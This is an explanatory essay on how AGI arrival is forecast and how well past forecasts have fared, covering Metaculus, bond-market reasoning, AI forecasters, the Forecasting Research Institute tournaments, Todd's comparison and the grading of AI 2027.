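- It passes a two-hour Turing test, in which expert judges who are trying to catch it out cannot tell it from a person.
- Given only instructions, it can assemble a complicated model car with robotic hands.
- It averages at least 90% on a large multiple-choice test covering dozens of academic subjects, with at least 75% in every subject.
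- It solves at least 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt.

Metaculus also has a question about "weakly general" AI, with easier conditions, one of which is learning to play an old Atari game. Both questions were written when language models were much weaker, and two of the four conditions above are benchmarks of the kind that AI companies now routinely report. The model car could be the last condition that AI meets. Because of the word "publicly", a company could also have AGI in its own data centre for months without resolving the question.

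Each forecaster draws a probability distribution over dates, and Metaculus averages the distributions, giving more weight to recent ones. In its published formula, a forecast's weight is proportional to e^√n, where n is its rank from oldest to newest. With 2,000 forecasters, the newest 60 or so forecasts carry half the weight. The combined forecast can therefore respond to news within days even if most people never update theirs. However, it also represents far fewer people than the number of forecasters suggests, and these are the people who have been following AI most recently.

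In February 2026, Metaculus's combined forecast gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033. In 2020, the median had been 50 years away. But over the year to February 2026, the 25% and 50% dates both moved two years later, only partly because a year had passed without AGI. The AI Futures Project also moved its dates later during 2025. The February 2026 figures predate METR's tests of Claude Mythos Preview and its assessment of Anthropic, the two pieces of evidence that shortened other forecasts most in 2026.

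Forecasters on Metaculus earn points for accuracy. This incentive works well when a question closes in three months, but someone who predicts that AGI will arrive in the 2030s will wait years for any reward. Anyone who thinks AGI will upend society may also doubt that the points will matter by then. The site's good record on elections and economic statistics is therefore only a moderate reason to trust its forecast of when AGI will arrive.

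Samotsvety has the same problem, though its track record is even better. In 2023 the team gave about a 28% chance of AGI by 2030, on Metaculus's definition, a much shorter timeline than it had forecast a year before. Nobody can tell how much of the forecast reflects its members' knowledge of AI and how much reflects their interest in it, since people seldom acquire one without the other.

Selection of this kind probably explains much of the spread between sources. In February 2026, 59 people attending a summit on existential risk were surveyed about AGI, and their median date for a 50% chance of it was 2033, the same as on Metaculus that month. That spring, LEAP's experts, whom the institute recruited for their standing in several professions, gave a date about two decades later. The surveys define AGI differently, but that probably doesn't account for the whole gap.

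### What interest rates imply

Points and survey payments are small incentives compared with the trillions of dollars that investors have at stake in government bonds. In 2023, Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argued that bond prices already reflect a forecast of transformative AI.

Long-term real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, should be high before transformative AI arrives, whether it turns out well or badly. If people expect AI to make them several times richer within 20 years, they have more reason to borrow and spend now and less reason to save, because a dollar will matter less to them when they are rich. If they expect AI to kill everyone, they have no reason to save for the years afterwards. Either expectation increases borrowing relative to saving, which pushes interest rates up. Real rates were low in 2023, and Chow, Halperin and Mazlish concluded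 from this that markets did not expect transformative AI within about 30 years.

A standard formula in economics gives the size of the effect:

r = ρ + γg

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience, g is the growth rate of consumption, and γ measures how quickly extra money loses value to people as they get richer. With ρ at 1%, γ at 1 and g at 2%, the real rate is 3%. If everyone knew growth was about to jump to 30%, the rate would be 31%.

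Investors are not certain, and their uncertainty greatly weakens the signal. The next table shows the annual real rate on a 30-year bond, using the same values and assuming that growth will either jump to 30% in ten years or stay at 2% permanently.

| Chance of the jump | Real rate on a 30-year bond |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.3% |
| 25% | 4.0% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 90% | 10.6% |
| 100% | 21.7% |

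A 10% chance of transformative AI raises real interest rates by only a third of a percentage point. A bond keeps its full value in the 90% of scenarios without transformative AI, and those scenarios largely determine its price. Government borrowing or central bank policy can easily move real rates by as much. Low rates are therefore decent evidence that investors do not give transformative AI a 50% chance within ten years, but practically no evidence about whether they give it 5% or 15%.

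The main objection is that investors may be wrong. A market price is a good forecast when people who know better can profit by correcting it. Someone who expects transformative AI by 2035 can bet that long-term rates will rise, but the bet pays only once other investors agree, which may not happen until shortly before the AI arrives. Until then the bettor may lose money for years, and the winnings will be worth little if the AI then makes everyone rich or kills everyone. A few believers with limited funds also can't move a market this large.

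Chow, Halperin and Mazlish could reply that a believer gains before the bet pays off, by borrowing cheaply and spending the money now. This is true, but lenders limit how much anyone can borrow against a future the lenders don't expect. The objection seems strong enough that interest rates are best treated as one more survey, whose respondents have a great deal of money and mostly haven't studied AI. Rates are still worth watching, because a sharp rise in long-term real rates that nothing else explained would be evidence that a very large number of cautious people had changed their minds.

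### AI systems as forecasters

In 2026, AI forecasting systems matched skilled human forecasters on standard questions, such as whether a central bank will cut its interest rate by a certain date. An AI system can read hundreds of news articles on such a question, look up how often similar events have happened and update its answer every day. It would be useful if the same systems could also forecast AGI.

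The record of AI forecasting systems does not yet show that they can predict events decades away. Standard questions close within weeks or months, so a developer can collect thousands of results in a year and learn which methods work, but a forecast about 2045 can't be checked until then. The skills may also differ, because finding recent news helps a lot with predicting next month's events but hardly at all with events decades away. When a question is also open on a public platform, an AI can start from the human forecast, which makes that forecast easier to match.

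Conditional forecasts are even harder to check. For example, policymakers would like to know how much later a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive if the United States and China agreed to limit training runs in 2028. If the two countries don't do so, the forecast can't be scored. When each condition has a 5% chance of being met, a tester needs about twenty such questions to get one result on average. Even then, the tester learns only what happened after the agreement, not what would have happened without it.

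AI systems are also a poor source of independent opinion on when AGI will arrive. They are trained on text that includes the surveys, models and arguments of human forecasters, so their answers may largely be a mixture of those forecasters' views.

Researchers could still use AI forecasters to study question wording. AI Impacts can't ask one person about both "every task" and "every occupation" without the first answer affecting the second. But it could give each of these wordings, and fifty others, to a fresh copy of an AI system and measure how much the wording alone changes the forecast date.

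## How accurate past forecasts have been

Nobody can score a forecast of AGI in 2035 until AGI arrives or 2035 ends. For now, people can score closed short-range questions, such as the best benchmark score at the end of 2025, and the early steps of longer forecasts, such as the revenue *AI 2027* predicted for a given month. Both need precise wording. *2025 in AI predictions*, a collection of dated predictions about that year, includes Jessica Taylor's 2023 guess that AI might manage one word puzzle but would still fail at something similar that people find easy. Taylor later graded this as false.

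### Predictions before 2015

The best-known study of older predictions is Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala's 2012 paper *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To*, which analysed 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. Experts disagreed widely, and their dates looked no different from those of non-experts or from predictions that had already failed. Experts and non-experts alike most often predicted that AI would arrive in 15 to 25 years.

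Forecasts that always put AI about twenty years away probably don't depend much on evidence, but they don't show that AI will always be far off. Someone who repeated that forecast every year from 1960 onwards would be wrong for decades, then right when AI was actually twenty years away. The study is better evidence that expertise in AI did little to help people predict when it would arrive.

From 2011 to 2015 IARPA, a research agency for the American intelligence services, sponsored a forecasting tournament in which participants gave probabilities on questions that would soon be resolved. Scoring the forecasts made it possible to identify people and methods that did much better than the baselines, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. Most later tests of AI forecasts have also scored probabilities on short-term questions.

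### Benchmark forecasts from 2016 to 2025

AI Impacts' 2016 survey asked researchers about 32 AI milestones. In Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander (2023) compared their answers with what happened and judged them "just right" overall. Researchers did worse in the 2022 survey, often misjudging milestones that AI had already reached.

From 2021 to 2023 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of scores on benchmarks such as MATH, a set of competition problems. AI experts and superforecasters both predicted scores that were far too low. By the second year the AI experts had improved, but the superforecasters were still underestimating progress.

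The Forecasting Research Institute found the same pattern when it scored its 2022 tournament. By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to the AI results that occurred.

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
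| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

All four results depend on how quickly language models improve, so together they are closer to one large surprise than to four. Multiplying the probabilities as if the results were independent gives about 1 in 32,000 for the superforecasters and about 1 in 500 for the experts, which makes the combined outcome look too unlikely. Even so, both groups underestimated the chance of these results.

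Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters were almost exactly as accurate as the other group. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology. For example, they expected machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 as they actually did. Individual forecasters in both groups were also no more accurate than a simple rule that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but there was no evidence that the median was more accurate than this rule.

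According to an analysis published by Open Philanthropy, forecasters predicting AI progress in a Metaculus tournament with cash prizes underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated computation, publication counts and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators.

The AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, surveyed a very different group about 2025, recruiting 421 people mostly through social media and its newsletter. Half of them expected AI to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Their median forecasts for benchmarks were mostly good, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The forecasts were seven points too high on a programming benchmark, 13 too low on a computer-use benchmark, and 20 too low on a cybersecurity benchmark.

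Even this group badly underestimated revenue. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to be earning at a combined rate of $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, but they would probably have guessed too low even with the correct figure of about $6.4 billion. Many of them assumed that revenue would grow at most threefold in a year, which would have brought it to only $19 billion, and it grew 4.8-fold.

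### Todd's comparison

In October 2026 Todd compared the previous 18 months of progress with forecasts by superforecasters, AI experts, company leaders and himself. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. Experts had also underestimated it, but by less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic.

| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
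| LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of hard programming problems | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% at the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

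Todd's forecasts for the two benchmarks were above average, so most other people missed by more. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that only the most optimistic quarter of superforecasters expected AI to score 60% or more on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro by 2030.

Most of the formal forecasts came from the institute's expert panel, LEAP, which Todd joined in August 2025. The institute wrote the questions in advance, which limits cherry-picking, but Todd still chose which ones to show. He also added a survey of researchers, company leaders' statements, *AI 2027* and an earlier article of his own. He judged the leaders by a rule of thumb that what they expect in six months takes six to 18 months, so their result is less precise than the others.

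The timing of the comparison also makes underestimates easier to find. AI can beat a forecast for December 2026 months early, but a scorer can't tell that it has missed one until December. Suppose five of ten such forecasts will turn out too low and five too high. In October, a scorer might find that AI has already beaten three and missed none, even though the ten forecasts have no overall bias. This can't explain errors as large as those for FrontierMath, but it weakens the claim that almost everyone underestimated AI progress. Todd's median revenue forecast of $225 billion for the end of 2026 may still prove too high.

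Todd attributes his errors partly to treating a rise from 2% to 4% as equal to one from 10% to 12%, when it is closer to one from 10% to 20%. A better method is to extrapolate the odds of solving a problem. FrontierMath scores rose from 2% in late 2024 to about 40% a year later, which multiplies the odds by 33. Another year at that rate gives 96%, very close to the actual result. But OpenAI had announced a score of 24% in December 2024, only weeks after the 2% figure. Starting from 24%, the same method gives 58% for the end of 2026, so a careful forecaster could have got either answer.

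### The Millennium problem

The largest miss was in mathematics. According to Todd, in December 2024 the median AI researcher in AI Impacts' survey expected AI to solve a famous open problem in about 2054, roughly 29 years later. OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, after less than two years. The problem is to determine whether the equations of fluid flow can break down, and it is one of the Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize.

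A forecast that misses by 28 years can be the same error as one that gives the event a low probability, though it sounds worse. If someone thinks the chance of a solution is the same every year and reaches 50% after 29 years, they give it about a 4% chance of coming within the first 21 months. Todd himself had put the chance of such a solution by December 2027 at 7%.

Forecasters who had seen much more evidence were almost as surprised. According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), top human and AI forecasters in the summer of 2026 gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium problem that year. At 5% every half-year, the chance would reach 50% in about seven years, much sooner than the researchers had assumed, but the forecast was still too low. Todd had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights. That assumption was reasonable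 in 2025, and many forecasts for AI research depend on a similar one.

Alexander calls AI a forecasting anomaly because methods that work well in other fields keep producing forecasts that underestimate AI progress, though he adds that some experts don't think there is a problem. Good forecasters can err in the same direction for a few years through bad luck if most of the errors share one cause, such as the success of reasoning models. But the underestimates go back to at least 2021, before those models existed, so bad luck is becoming a weaker explanation.

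### Grading AI 2027

*AI 2027* makes enough numerical predictions for its forecasters to check it as events unfold. In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated a "pace of progress" for each predicted quantity. If the world takes twelve months to reach a level that the scenario reaches in nine, the pace is 75%. They put the overall pace at roughly 65%. At that rate, the scenario's takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029 instead of during 2027.

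The overall figure depends on the averaging method. Averaging by category gave 58% to 66%, while the individual predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo thought the lower range was the better indicator. In August the AI Futures Project raised its estimate to between 70% and 90%. Part of the rise came from new data, but the project had also stopped counting its benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including one that had been well behind.

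| Quantity | In *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, in mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's value reaches $500 billion | June 2025 | By October 2025 |
| Leading company's annualised revenue in late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's annualised revenue in September 2026 | $38 billion | About $65 billion |

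For time horizons, the result depends on which forecast curve METR's measurements are compared with. They were rising at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the project's 2025 model. But the graph that the project published with the scenario contained an error, and the measurements were rising at only 0.66 times the pace of that curve.

Uplift was furthest behind, at about 17% of the predicted pace. Most of the shortfall arose because Lifland and Kokotajlo had since lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping researchers in early 2025. Their estimate for the end of 2025 was therefore close to their original estimate for the scenario's start, though uplift may have grown roughly as predicted from the lower base. Uplift matters more to the scenario than any benchmark because the scenario's takeoff depends on AI speeding up research, but it is also the hardest quantity for outsiders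 to check. METR's November assessment of Anthropic, if correct, moved uplift from far behind the scenario to somewhat ahead.

An outside review, *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), concluded that the AI 2027 scenario's predictions for August 2025 came true a month late, in September. Commenters disputed this. The scenario predicted a score on OSWorld, a test of computer use, but the review used a corrected version called OSWorld-Verified. One model scored eight points higher on the new version and another scored seven points lower, so it isn't clear which way the switch biased the result.

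They also disputed the programming score. The check used 82%, which the AI reached by making many attempts in parallel and choosing among them. One commenter calculated that, even if that result counts, scores had risen 12 points in six months, a third slower than the 15 points in five months that the scenario implied. Lifland and Kokotajlo's own grading was stricter because they did not use the parallel results.

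A more basic objection was that a firm sceptic of *AI 2027* would probably have predicted much the same scores for 2025. One sceptic in the discussion said that their technical expectations differed from the scenario's only from the start of 2027, when AI begins to do research without people. The project's success with 2025 therefore shows that its forecasters understood the existing trends, but it is very little evidence about whether those trends will lead to the takeoff the scenario describes.

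### Dates that were too early

People who predicted dramatic changes by a fixed date have a worse record. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five well-known predictions by September 2026, and four of them had failed:

- Dario Amodei predicted that AI would write 90% of code by 2025.
- Elon Musk predicted AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025.
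- Sam Altman predicted that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.
- Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, predicted that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021.

The one correct prediction was a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad, an outcome the superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance. The site collects the "loudest" predictions, so its 20% success rate doesn't show how accurate forecasters are in general.

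Some of the four failures were worse than others. Amodei's prediction was too early and too broad, but it had the direction right, since AI probably did write most of Anthropic's own code by late 2025. Hinton's error was more fundamental. Bolt (2026) reported in *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do*, published in September 2026 by the conservative website Townhall, that Hinton had admitted he was wrong about jobs, because AI had raised productivity without eliminating the work. A forecast about an occupation has to be right about what AI can do, everything else the workers do, and how employers respond.

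Todd and most of the other forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. In the AI Digest's survey, some respondents thought that job losses and safety fears would make AI a leading public concern in 2025. The median forecast was that 2% of Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did, according to Epoch AI.

The most important forecast by company leaders, Anthropic's March 2025 forecast of powerful AI by early 2027, is still unresolved. If Todd's rule for six-month claims also applied to this forecast, powerful AI could arrive as late as early 2031, but there is no evidence that the rule applies. Six-month claims often concern a product the company is already building, whereas Anthropic's forecast depended on several generations of AI that did not yet exist.

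### From short-range accuracy to long-range dates

Accuracy in predicting 2025 gives little reason to prefer earlier or later dates for AGI. Respondents to the AI Digest's survey made predictions for 2025 and also said when they expected AI that does every task better than people. Those who expected it by 2030 predicted higher benchmark scores than the others and were very slightly less accurate, but the difference in accuracy could easily be chance.

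Epoch AI gives a good reason for this. Two people can expect identical benchmark scores and still disagree about AGI by decades, because they disagree about how much the benchmarks matter. That disagreement explained much of the difference between Lifland and Erdil in 2025. If one person gave a 50% chance to the scores that AI went on to achieve and another gave 40%, those scores favour the first person's view by only 5 to 4.

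Similarly, the Forecasting Research Institute found practically no correlation in the 2022 tournament between participants' short-range accuracy and their estimates of long-term risks, including the risk from AI. Those estimates were about catastrophe rather than AI timelines, and most of the questions that had closed were not about AI. The next batch of questions closes in 2030 and includes a better test, which is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%.

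Short-range accuracy is more useful for ruling forecasts out than for confirming them, because a model can be accurate in the short range and still have the wrong end point. If a forecast depends on time horizons doubling every seven months and they double every four, its date is wrong even if its reasoning about the end point is sound. Short-range checks revealed the errors in the inputs to Cotra's 2020 report and the AI Futures Model's failure to predict the acceleration of 2026.

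### How far to move a median

If forecasters have underestimated AI for years, how much earlier their dates should be depends on how long the faster pace lasts. A forecaster who thought in January 2026 that AGI needed ten more years of progress at the expected rate would have predicted it for the start of 2036. If progress is 40% faster throughout, those ten years take about seven, and the date moves to early 2033. If progress is 40% faster only during 2026, the date moves just five months earlier.

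In August 2026, Cotra scored ten of her own predictions for the year in *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). In January she had given AI an 80% chance of doing each of five tasks by December, and a 20% chance of doing each of five harder ones. By August, AI had solved the hardest problem at that year's Mathematical Olympiad and finished a Pokémon game about as quickly as a ten-year-old might. It had probably made a simple visual novel, and she thought it had, in spirit, produced mathematics worthy of a top journal. It was nowhere near organising a wedding for 100 guests. Her probabilities implied about five successes by December, so roughly four by mid-August was somewhat ahead of that pace. She estimated that AI was reaching milestones 30% to 50% sooner than she had predicted.

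Cotra did not think this should automatically raise her odds of the most extreme outcomes, such as an intelligence explosion. She had chosen tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and such tasks are also easier for AI. Almost all of the large underestimates have this bias, because they concern examinations, programming problems and proofs, where a computer or a marking scheme can check the answer. Revenue is the main exception, and it is important because customers don't pay for benchmark scores. Planning the wedding, like most jobs, takes months of reliable work with people who change their minds.

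Moving every forecast earlier would also count some evidence twice. The AI Futures Project has already moved its dates earlier three times in response to the same progress, so a further correction for past underestimates would need some other justification. LEAP's experts have more reason to move theirs. Their spring 2026 forecasts implied that time horizons would grow much more slowly after 2026 and not reach eight hours until 2030, whereas Todd thought in October that AI was on course for about six hours by December. AGI forecasts that depend on such a slowdown should move earlier, unless the forecaster can explain why the slowdown is still coming.
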